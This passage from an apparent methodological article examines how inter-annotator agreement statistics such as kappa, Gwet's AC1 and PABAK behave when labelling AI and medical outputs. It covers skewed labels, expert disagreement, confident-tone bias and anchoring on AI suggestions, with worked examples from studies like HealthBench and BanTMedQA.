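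Some of the unexplained 81.8 percent of the variance reflects agreement between physicians. The model has no term for the case, so the remainder includes cases where both physicians see that an answer plainly meets or misses a criterion. Since Scott's pi is a little under 0.4, two physicians share nearly 40 percent of the variance. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 points of that, so at least a fifth of the total variance is agreement that the model leaves unexplained. The other 60 percent or so of the total variance mixes slips with different views of particular cases, which can't be separated because no physician labelled the same case twice.

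Missing information was one of the few things associated with disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged HealthBench prompts by whether they involved uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as missing context or ambiguous wording, or only genuine medical uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | Reference |
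| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Medical uncertainty may have made no difference to disagreement because physicians can agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unclear. But if they don't know whether the patient is pregnant, each has to imagine a patient. The tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria physicians were applying, which could account for some of the gap.

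Disagreement also peaked on answers of middling quality, plausibly because clearly good and clearly bad answers are easier to agree on. The pattern also results partly from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of "met" labels, and a split between two physicians pulls that share towards the middle. When they excluded the case in question from the quality estimate, the relationship remained but explained only 3 percent.

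### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Jafari and colleagues found large differences between experts, while Borgohain and Mariathas found little variation attributable to individual physicians. Both can be right because the studies differ in what the experts had to decide, who the experts were, and what counts as a difference between them.

HealthBench's physicians gave a yes/no label on one written criterion, while the psychiatrists had to rate a broad quality such as empathy from 1 to 5. Such a rating can depend much more on how strict the rater is.

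The number of raters also matters, because one unusual rater among three can dominate the result. The variance of the three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries is 0.82, but 0.04 without Rater C. Among HealthBench's 186 physicians, a few people like Rater C would hardly affect the total. Jafari and colleagues also picked psychiatrists who were likely to differ, and they present their study as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

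The most important difference may be that the 2.4 percent covers only strictness that a physician applies to everything. Rater C's strictness varied by factor, so much of it cancels out in an overall average. The gap between A and C is 1.69 points on boundaries but 0.55 across all factors. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, this variation accounted for about half of the 15.8 percent attributed to the criterion. Together with the 2.4 percent, roughly 10 percent of the variance in labels depends on the physician, which is about a sixth of the variance that two physicians don't have in common.

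Even that analysis would miss standards that depend on the case. A physician who insists on a disclaimer only when the user seems isolated could be following a consistent principle, but HealthBench usually has only two labels per case, so this would look the same as a mistake. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to clinical approaches may also be inconsistency. Having experts relabel some outputs a few weeks later would help distinguish consistent standards from inconsistency in both settings.

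### Keeping the spread of labels or settling on one

Jafari and colleagues want developers to preserve expert disagreement. Averaging Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 for boundaries gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, although neither psychiatrist judged the response that way. The researchers propose that experts declare their clinical approach before labelling, that datasets keep the ratings separate by approach, and that strong disagreement should trigger more cautious AI behaviour or human review.

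Perspectivism is the view that labellers' differences carry information. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), its weak form may give some labellers more weight but still produces one label, while its strong form keeps the full distribution of labels. One way to use the distribution is to train a model on each labeller's answers instead of the majority's, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does.

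Preserving every label has drawbacks. It also preserves careless mistakes, so an expert who overlooked the warning about newborns would count as holding a minority view. Most datasets also have too few labels per output to show a distribution. If 30 percent of physicians would call an answer unsafe, two physicians chosen at random will give the same label 58 percent of the time, and the answer will look uncontroversial. Finally, a hospital with a spread of labels still needs a way to decide whether to use the chatbot.

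Adjudication, in which another expert or a discussion settles the label, works well when there is a fact to find. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist resolved disagreements about blood cancer patients by checking the records the original annotators had used. The haematologist also noted whether a disagreement came from an error that wouldn't alter a clinical decision or from different conclusions about how to manage the patient. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used both medical experts and fact-checkers to review disputed errors in AI-written medical answers, since a fact-checker can compare a statement with published sources without relying on clinical judgement.

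Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that longer discussion might produce conformity, that one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer. The VERA-MH clinicians' alpha of 0.77 is evidence that experts can agree about suicide risk. But those clinicians were applying a standard that others had written, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen it themselves.

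*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends resolving disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines and keeping disagreement that comes from labellers' beliefs and experiences. This seems the best general policy, but labels alone rarely show why labellers disagreed, so they should give a short reason, at least when they disagree. An adjudicator can then correct a label if the labeller missed a sentence, or ask for a missing detail such as the baby's age. If labellers applied different standards, choosing between them is a policy decision, and whoever makes it should publish the choice along with the original labels.

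## When nearly every output gets the same label

Labels are skewed when nearly all of them fall in one category. This happens often in evaluations of AI outputs, because many of the systems researchers test do acceptable work most of the time. With skewed labels, observed agreement can be much higher than chance-corrected agreement. Two labellers who each approve 95 percent of outputs must agree on at least 90 percent of them, even if they never reject the same one.

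### Two doctors' labels for 2,000 answers

Ahmed and colleagues built BanTMedQA from medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in Facebook groups. Ten general practitioners wrote the answers, so the labels apply to doctors' writing rather than AI outputs, but agreement is calculated the same way for both. Two doctors other than the author separately approved or rejected each of 2,000 answers, depending on whether it was medically correct and complete enough. The first and second reviewers each approved 95 percent of the answers and agreed on 90.4 percent.

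Those figures are enough to rebuild the whole table. Let x be the percentage of answers that both doctors rejected. Each doctor rejected 5 percent, so each was alone in rejecting 5 − x percent, and the two disagreed on 2(5 − x) percent. Since they disagreed on 9.6 percent, x is 0.2 percent, or 4 answers. The other cells follow by subtraction, and all four match the counts that Ahmed and colleagues published:

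| | Second doctor: approved | Second doctor: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: approved** | 1,804 | 96 | 1,900 |
| **First doctor: rejected** | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

The second doctor rejected 4 percent of the answers the first doctor rejected and 5.1 percent of those the first approved. One doctor's rejection was therefore no use in predicting the other's decision. They had 4 rejections in common, and chance alone would have produced about 5.

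Expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, which is slightly higher than the observed 0.904, so Cohen's kappa is −0.011. Gwet's AC1 is 0.894 for the same table. Ahmed and colleagues also report the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is 0.808. PABAK is the same as Bennett's S. With two categories it equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, so it adds no information to the observed agreement.

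Ahmed and colleagues consider kappa uninformative for labels this skewed, but they don't claim that chance-corrected agreement was high. They argue that the dataset is protected anyway, because an answer was kept only if both doctors approved it. This rule improves the dataset only if the 196 discarded answers were worse than the rest. If rejections were unrelated to quality, a dataset in which 5 percent of answers were faulty would still be about 5 percent faulty afterwards.

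Carelessness could explain the lack of shared rejections. The doctors spent about a minute on each rating, although a question and its answer together averaged only 65 words. The instructions may also have contributed. Doctors were supposed to reject clinically incomplete answers, but also to reserve rejection for those that were "genuinely incorrect or nonrelevant", so two careful doctors could have treated an incomplete answer differently.

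It may also be that very few of the answers were faulty. The 95 percent interval for kappa runs from −0.050 to 0.029, and its upper end limits how well the doctors could have been detecting faults. If 5 percent of the answers were faulty and the doctors' mistakes were independent, each doctor rejected at most about 21 percent of the faulty ones. If only four of the 2,000 answers were faulty, each doctor could have rejected 88 percent of those and still produced a kappa within the interval. We can't determine from the labels alone which case is closer to the truth.

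### What labellers would score without reading

Two people who each approved 95 percent of answers at random would agree on about 90.5 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.81 and an AC1 of 0.895. The doctors scored slightly lower on every measure, though the differences are well within sampling error.

Because each doctor rejected 5 percent, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.89, the value it would have had if they shared no rejections. The observed 0.894 is close to the bottom of the possible range, 0.89 to 1. Menzner and Leidner calculate the same kind of minimum for their four news sentences with 31 bias codes, where AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83. They recommend publishing this minimum alongside the coefficient.

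They also simulated annotators who labelled at random. When 80 percent of the labels were positive, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while a coefficient with Scott's correction stayed close to 0. By comparison, simulated annotators who knew the right label but made errors 10 percent of the time had an AC1 of 0.65 when positive and negative labels were equally common. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) explain in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that AC1 behaves this way partly because its expected agreement can't exceed 0.5, even if some labellers classify at random. AC1's expected agreement for the BanTMedQA labels is 0.095, whereas random labellers with the doctors' approval rate would agree 90.5 percent of the time.

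Skew also helps automated graders. A grader that approved every BanTMedQA answer would match each doctor on 95 percent of them, although the doctors matched each other on only 90.4 percent. Its AC1 with each doctor would be 0.947, also higher than the AC1 between the doctors. This grader would pass a standard that requires agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other, even though its kappa with each doctor would be 0.

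This can also happen outside BanTMedQA. If two experts reject the same number of outputs but share fewer than half of their rejections, a grader that approves everything will agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. The common label doesn't have to be favourable. A grader that always answered 2 would have matched 92 percent of the boundary ratings from the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2.

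*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) draws a conclusion that is open to this objection. Three experts checked labels that a language model had assigned to records of AI agents' work. They agreed with the model's labels 95.7 percent of the time and with each other 92.6 percent of the time, but their kappa with each other was only 0.067. The paper presents the two agreement rates as evidence that the model's labels are comparable in quality to human ones. But experts who accepted 95.7 percent of the labels at random would agree with each other only 91.8 percent of the time. Skew alone would therefore make agreement with the model higher, so the comparison is not evidence that the labels are good, though they may well be.

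### The dispute over the kappa paradox

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to cases where agreement is high but kappa is low, which became known as the kappa paradox. Researchers now often cite it as a reason to omit kappa. Validators for *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of economic guidance from language models, approved nearly all the translations they checked. The study reports PABAK instead of kappa and describes all three of its values as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. With two categories, validators who approved 95 percent of translations at random would have a PABAK of 0.81, which gets the same description. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale's descriptions are also unsuitable for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with those of kappa.

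Gwet (2013) argues against kappa in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* on the grounds that a coefficient that isn't high when raters strongly agree does not measure agreement. Whether the raters can detect a rare trait is a separate question, which needs a different study design and different statistics. As Moons and Vandervieren (2023) summarise it in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters*, Gwet also objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement uses every rating, as though raters had assigned all of them at random. Gwet's AC1 also has a practical advantage. In simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner, it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

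Krippendorff, whose alpha behaves like kappa when labels are skewed, is the main defender of low coefficients in such cases. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, by Zhao, Liu and Deng, lists 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities of agreement coefficients. In one example, two doctors give the same test for a rare disease to 1,000 people. Each doctor finds one case, but in different people, so they agree on 998 people and kappa is −0.001. AC1 would be 0.998. Krippendorff replied in 2013 that such a test is "totally unreliable", because it never led both doctors to find the disease in the same person, and that a coefficient near zero is the right result.

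Gwet called this reply demagogic, and pointed out that the coefficients are just as low if the disease is very common and each doctor finds only one healthy person. That is true but a weak objection, because kappa treats the two categories alike, and in the reversed example the doctors have given no sign that they can recognise a healthy person.

Agreement and detection are different, as Gwet says, but people who use labels to keep bad answers out of a dataset, or to judge whether a chatbot is safe, need to know about detection. Gwet recommends the odds ratio for rare traits, and for BanTMedQA it leads to the same conclusion as kappa. The odds that the second doctor rejected an answer were 0.78 times as high when the first had rejected it as when the first had not, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.28 to 2.2. That interval includes 1, which would mean no relationship.

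Kappa's critics are on firmer ground when researchers treat a low value as proof of poor labelling. Moons and Vandervieren quote a defence of kappa by Kraemer and colleagues (2002), who point out that any measure struggles to achieve high reliability when the subjects are very similar. A hypothetical example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that careful doctors reject 70 percent of faulty answers and 2 percent of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

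| | Careful doctors, 2% of answers faulty | Random labels with the same rejection rate | Careful doctors, 20% of answers faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| **Chance that the second doctor shares a rejection** | 30% | 3% | 63% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.28 | 0 | 0.56 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The careful doctors have a kappa of only 0.28 when few answers are faulty, which Landis and Koch would call "fair". Their kappa doubles when more answers are faulty, though they are no better at labelling. AC1 is nearly the same for them as for people who don't read the answers, and it falls when the labels become more useful. Zero means something different for each coefficient, so Menzner and Leidner don't regard the coefficients as right or wrong. They also cite Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather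 than correcting it. A researcher who replaces kappa with AC1 because the labels are skewed is therefore no longer measuring the same thing.

The same raters can have very different kappas within one study. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) evaluates a method for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments. On the form of the summaries, two raters gave the same score to 78.6 percent of the issues and were never more than one point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11. This is consistent with six of the 28 issues being marked down by only one rater and none by both. On a count of the reasons for citations, where the values were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. The raters could evidently agree, but the scores for form don't show whether they could recognise a badly formed summary.

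### When every label is the same

If both labellers approve everything, observed and expected agreement are both 1 and kappa becomes 0/0. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two raters who both mark 100 items "pass", and calls kappa "undefined, not perfect". Alpha is also undefined, because expected disagreement is zero. AC1 and PABAK are both 1, the highest possible score. The two clinicians who marked all twelve answers about infant fever safe would therefore score 1 on both metrics, even though half the answers were dangerous.

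Undefined values also occur in studies with many codes. Researchers often calculate kappa for each code and take the average, but if nobody used one of the codes, its kappa is undefined and so is the average. Moons and Vandervieren describe an alternative that averages observed agreement and expected agreement over all the codes first, then calculates a single kappa. In simulations they cite, this pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than the average was. But an unused code adds nothing to the top or bottom of the pooled fraction, so pooled kappa doesn't measure whether labellers would recognise the fault it describes if that fault occurred.

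### How much information the labels hold

A low coefficient can mean that labellers failed to agree, or that the sample varied too little to show whether they could. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (Krippendorff, 2011) distinguishes these two cases. When labels vary little, they contain little information about how reliable the labelling is, whatever the coefficient's value. Krippendorff therefore developed two measures of this information to accompany alpha. They are comparable to statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists.

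A second set of labels from BanTMedQA illustrates the problem. Ahmed and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite patients' questions in standard Bangla and English. Two annotators then checked whether 500 of the rewrites were faithful to the originals. Both approved 490, and each rejected 5 that the other approved. Kappa was −0.010 and AC1 was 0.980.

The 95 percent interval for kappa on the rewritten questions, from −0.016 to −0.004, is misleadingly narrow. If the annotators had agreed on just one of their five rejections, kappa would have been 0.19. Among the 2,000 medical answers, one more shared rejection would have moved kappa by only 0.01. The medical answers are therefore fairly good evidence that the doctors' rejections were unrelated, but the rewritten questions provide almost no evidence either way. Ahmed and colleagues instead point out that both annotators approved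 98 percent of the questions, which is reassuring only if the annotators would have noticed an unfaithful one.

Information theory offers a way to measure what one labeller's labels reveal about another's. Klemens (2012), in *Mutual Information as a Measure of Intercoder Agreement*, starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a set of labels is:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of labels in each category. If a labeller approves half of the outputs, the entropy is 1 bit per label. If the labeller approves everything, the entropy is 0, because you know each label before you see it. If a doctor approves 95 percent of answers, the entropy is 0.286 bits per label.

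Mutual information is the part of this entropy that disappears once you know the other labeller's label. For each cell of the table, you compare the observed share of answers with the share expected if the labels were unrelated:

mutual information = sum of observed share × log₂(observed share / expected share)

For the 2,000 medical answers, the terms are:

- both approved: 0.902 × log₂(0.902/0.9025) = −0.00072
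- only one approved (two cells): 2 × 0.048 × log₂(0.048/0.0475) = 0.00145
- both rejected: 0.002 × log₂(0.002/0.0025) = −0.00064

They add up to 0.00009 bits, or 0.03 percent of the 0.286 bits in each doctor's label. Even that is probably noise. Two unrelated sets of 2,000 labels would share about 0.0004 bits on average, because random samples rarely match their expected shares exactly.

Mutual information is not itself a measure of agreement, since two doctors who always gave opposite labels would share as much of it as two who always gave the same one. Klemens therefore keeps only the terms for matching labels and divides their sum by the average entropy of the two labellers. The table below compares the medical answers with the 100 chatbot answers from the earlier example, which two experts labelled safe or unsafe:

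| | 100 chatbot answers | 2,000 medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 80% | 90.4% |
| **Average entropy** | 0.873 bits | 0.286 bits |
| **Mutual information** | 0.212 bits | 0.00009 bits |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.529 | −0.011 |
| **Klemens's index** | 0.479 | −0.005 |

The labels with lower observed agreement share over 2,000 times as much information. Klemens's index is close to kappa in both columns, as Klemens also found in most of 336 comparisons between people coding survey interviews, but it weights agreement on rare categories more heavily. In one of Klemens's examples, two raters sort ten items into three categories and agree on eight. The index is 0.663 if they agree on both items in the rarest category and 0.613 if they agree on only one, while kappa is 0.688 in both cases.

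If one rater gives every item the same label, kappa and Klemens's index are both 0, no matter how often the other rater agrees. Labels that don't vary contain no information for either coefficient to measure, so switching coefficients can't replace collecting better labels.

### Better reporting and better samples

The simplest improvement is to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of shared rejections divided by the two labellers' combined rejections, which equals the F1 score for that label. For the medical answers, agreement is 8/200, or 4 percent, on rejections and 3,608/3,800, or 95 percent, on approvals. For the 100 chatbot answers, it is 67 percent on "unsafe" and 86 percent on "safe". Each figure is best compared with how common the label is, because doctors who rejected 5 percent of answers at random would have agreed on about 5 percent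 of their rejections. Menzner and Leidner recommend inspecting both figures alongside any overall coefficient.

Separate figures can reveal that annotators rarely or never rejected the same outputs, but measuring how well they agree on rejections requires a sample with more faulty or borderline outputs. In Ahmed and colleagues' work, two doctors also rated AI models' answers on a five-point scale, and these answers varied widely in quality, with average scores from below 1 percent for the worst model to 74 percent for the best. The doctors gave exactly the same rating only 62.5 percent of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.76. The comparison is imperfect because these doctors had a reference answer and could give partial credit. Still, it shows that doctors with similar training can reach high chance-corrected agreement on medical answers when the answers clearly differ in quality.

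Researchers can collect outputs that are likely to be faulty by using weaker models, choosing answers that an automated grader scored low, or planting errors themselves. Sometimes they can combine sets they already have. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design, with most pairs of answers expected to be equivalent in one set and most expected to favour the plainer answer in another. If annotators labelled a mix of the two sets, kappa would show whether they could tell the two kinds of pair apart.

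The kappa from a sample enriched with faulty outputs applies only to that mixture of outputs. The share of outputs labelled faulty will also be too high unless researchers reweight the results to match the normal mixture. Labellers who find a fault in one of every five answers may also look harder than they would if faults were rare.

Researchers should also choose their main coefficient before they see the labels, as Menzner and Leidner advise, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. Reporting several coefficients is still useful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives alpha, kappa and observed agreement together, because almost every label for some safety criteria is "no". Ideally, researchers should publish the full table, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Readers could not have learned from a PABAK of 0.808 alone that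 the doctors agreed on only 4 rejections.

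## When labellers agree for the wrong reason

The two doctors who labelled BanTMedQA's answers almost never rejected the same one, and kappa detected this. But if labellers agree on individual answers because they respond to the same irrelevant feature, kappa can't detect the problem.

Suppose two people label chatbot answers "correct" or "incorrect". Half of the answers are correct and half have a confident tone, but the two properties are unrelated. Each labeller, independently of the other, marks confident answers "correct" and hesitant ones "incorrect" 90 percent of the time, and does the opposite the other 10 percent. They therefore agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the answers. Expected agreement is 50 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.32/0.50 = 0.64, or "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Yet each labeller is right only half the time, because tone is unrelated to correctness.

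Now compare them with two people who ignore tone and judge correctness with 90 percent accuracy, making independent mistakes:

| | Both follow tone | Both judge correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **Both say "correct"** | 410 | 410 |
| **They disagree** | 180 | 180 |
| **Both say "incorrect"** | 410 | 410 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Labels that are right** | 50% | 90% |
| **Agreed labels that are right** | 50% | 99% |

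The disagreements split evenly in both cases, so the two pairs produce identical tables of labels. Every agreement coefficient depends only on that table, so each coefficient is the same for both pairs.

Adding labellers can increase false confidence. If a researcher assumes that each labeller is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently, two "correct" labels imply odds of 81 to 1 that the answer is correct, and five imply odds of 59,049 to 1. If all five follow tone, the true odds are still even. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that anyone who treats judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the same bias affects every judge. If that bias makes judges approve a wrong label as readily as a right one, asking more of them to inspect it provides no information. Under some conditions, asking for a new label instead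 of an opinion on the existing one can resolve the doubt.

The crowdworkers' summary ratings that Narayanan reanalysed may be a real example. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the five were responding to something in common. But the experts' average ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at 0.07 or less. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. Differences between the source articles explained 11 to 16 percent of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, so part of what they agreed on was which article a summary came from. Narayanan ruled out summary length as the explanation but did not find the cause, and does not claim that the experts were right.

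### Confident and fluent text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers marked the errors in each output. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labelled 300 outputs themselves for each type of error.

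The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so in assertive outputs and less so in hesitant ones. They reported more factual errors in hesitant outputs than in those written without an instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the hesitant outputs. In an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers' AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good agreement.

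An overall impression can also influence specific labels. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one shown. The crowdworkers rated these lower than the output beside them over 97 percent of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show how far tone would sway specialists with time to check each claim.

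*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of a model's explanations and its internal certainty. Tone might still be a useful cue if models wrote confidently only when they had good reason, but this result gives little sign that they do.

Automated graders can share this weakness. In an experiment reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers sound more confident shifted the verdict towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline method, but by at most 2 with the most resistant method. If people and a grader both favour confident answers, the grader will look accurate when researchers compare its labels with human ones. *AltRA-Test* (2026) acknowledges that such shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as its reference, including its own.

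### AI suggestions shown before judgement

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing a model's labels first affects the labels people choose, in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people read each excerpt and selected the themes it mentioned from a list of 20. Some worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted in the form, and could change any of them.

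When five people worked without help, all five chose only 8 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for an excerpt. When the form was pre-filled with the suggestions, all five chose 38 percent. The share that at least three people chose rose from 40 percent to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

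The suggestions also changed the results. The unaided majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, but people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels did not change. People with suggestions felt they understood the task better but did no better on test questions.

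Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so their experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Suggestions can help by reminding someone of a theme they overlooked, but they can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose two people each label 80 percent of outputs correctly on a yes/no question, with independent mistakes, so they agree on 68 percent. They then see suggestions from a model that is right 70 percent of the time, and each adopts 80 percent of them without further thought. Their agreement rises to 87 percent, while their accuracy falls to 72 percent.

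People differ in how readily they accept suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which used a more objective task, people reviewed labels that an AI had filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the wrong labels. This comparison excludes more than half of the participants, who skipped the survey about attitudes.

Some of the agreement that a model's suggestions create is useful. If two people mark the start of an event in a video a second apart, the difference probably means nothing, but if one calls the event a fight and the other a game, they have understood it differently. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to measure these two kinds of difference separately. Their 18 volunteers each labelled ten surveillance-style videos, five from scratch and five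 with segments and labels suggested by a model.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between pairs of people (adjusted mutual information) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Entropy of event labels | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of "normal" and "abnormal" | 0.64 | 0.60 |

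The volunteers' start and end times moved closer together, but the variety of their labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that the model mainly helped people place boundaries and did not greatly reduce differences of interpretation. The editing records fit this account, as volunteers left only 24 percent of the suggested segments unchanged, relabelled half, and reversed the "normal" or "abnormal" flag on 32 percent.

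However, entropy is weak evidence that disagreement survived, because it combines differences between people with variety within a video. If two people agree that the first half of a video is normal and the second half abnormal, the entropy is the same as if one labelled the whole video normal and the other labelled it all abnormal. Volunteers also never deleted a suggested segment, so the model may have influenced which events they considered. Gutiérrez and colleagues accept that their pilot is too small to rule out subtle anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

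One precaution is to have people label each text before considering any model output, as Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did with their main annotators in *WhoSaidIt*. The researchers used disagreements with the model mainly to choose texts for further checking.

### Discussion and common training

Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead people to defer to one another. In *SummEval* (2020), the source of the ratings that Narayanan reanalysed, three experts first rated the summaries separately, with an alpha of 0.41. In a second round, they could see one another's ratings and rechecked any of their own that were more than two points from a colleague's. Alpha rose to 0.71. The report on the dataset acknowledges that this procedure could have pulled ratings towards the average. No comparison group rechecked its ratings without seeing the others', so we can't tell how much of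 the rise came from corrections and how much from conformity.

According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studies have found that discussion in grant panels reduces disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable. This can happen because discussion brings the scores within one panel closer, while another panel might settle on a different score for the same proposal. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line.

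*OpinSummEval* (2023) let annotators discuss the guidelines but not individual scores, to avoid what it calls "false agreement". However, annotators had to relabel any batch with a kappa below 0.61. Relabelling only the low-kappa batches tends to raise agreement even if nobody's judgement improves, because some batches have a low kappa by chance.

Common training is a plausible source of shared error, but no experiment seems to have trained some labellers together and others separately, then compared both groups' labels with an independent standard. The nearest large body of evidence is observational. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers disagreed slightly less when more of them were the same gender. But reviewers whom funders had chosen for their subject expertise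 disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, which doesn't fit the simple idea that specialists think alike. Neither gender nor expertise directly measures common training, and the scores don't show who was right. Hesselberg and colleagues warn, however, that very high agreement could mean reviewers are too similar to notice what their colleagues miss.

### Rubrics narrowed to what is easy to agree on

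Researchers can raise agreement by dropping the criteria that labellers disagree on. In the study of chatbot replies to distressed Reddit users, weighted kappa averaged 0.63 over the three behaviours. Dropping one of them, endorsement of the user's interpretation, would raise the average to 0.75, but the evaluation would no longer cover the behaviour that worried the researchers most.

No one appears to have tested whether gradually narrowing a rubric for AI outputs raises agreement while lowering validity. Medical educators have studied a similar choice, between checklists of specific actions and an expert's overall rating of a trainee. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* reports that checklists add reliability but often fail to capture why a trainee performed badly. In a test of 45 physicians' heart-scanning skills, *Objective structured assessment of technical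 competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the checklist more reliable, though both methods distinguished levels of expertise. Earlier studies it cites found that experts' overall ratings were better at measuring growing competence.

A narrow checklist doesn't guarantee reliability either. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that the checklist was the least reliable of three formats. Scores on a knowledge test correlated at 0.27 with overall ratings, but their 0.14 correlation with the checklist was not statistically significant.

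Rewriting a rubric can also change what a label means. Gao and colleagues replaced broad instructions for inferring facts about a speaker from a short text with more detailed ones. Under the new rules, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer implied that the speaker was vegetarian. For labels of the speaker's gender, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The researchers chose many of the texts because a model disagreed with the old labels, so these figures exaggerate the change across the whole collection. Still, labellers on two teams with different rubrics could agree well within each team while the teams measured different things.

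*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) argues that people who create labelled data rarely consider content validity, which is whether the labels cover the concept they are supposed to measure. It also recommends checking whether labels correlate too strongly with something they shouldn't capture. For correctness labels, tone would be an obvious thing to check.

### When a blind expert rejects what coders agree on

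*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between labellers with an outside expert's preferences. Three trained people and five AI models applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages educators had sent to an AI platform. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. The figure for people is based on about 285 messages that all three had coded. If agreement is taken as a measure of quality, as it usually is, the models did considerably worse than the people.

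The researchers then asked an education specialist, who had taught in schools and had taken no part in the coding, to judge 855 pairs of code sets. Both sets in a pair were for the same message, and they appeared in random order without showing who or what had chosen them. The specialist could prefer either set, accept both or reject both. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model that produced a preference, the specialist chose the person's codes 51.5 percent of the time (95 percent interval 47 to 56 percent).

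That near tie depends on the mix of models. The specialist preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the people in 59 percent of decisive comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37 percent. The low overlap with people is therefore weak evidence about any one model's quality.

For some codes on which people agreed moderately well, the specialist usually sided with the models:

| Code | Overlap between people | Specialist sided with the code when only a person applied it | Specialist sided with the code when only a model applied it |
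|---|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 0.48 | 30% | 61% |
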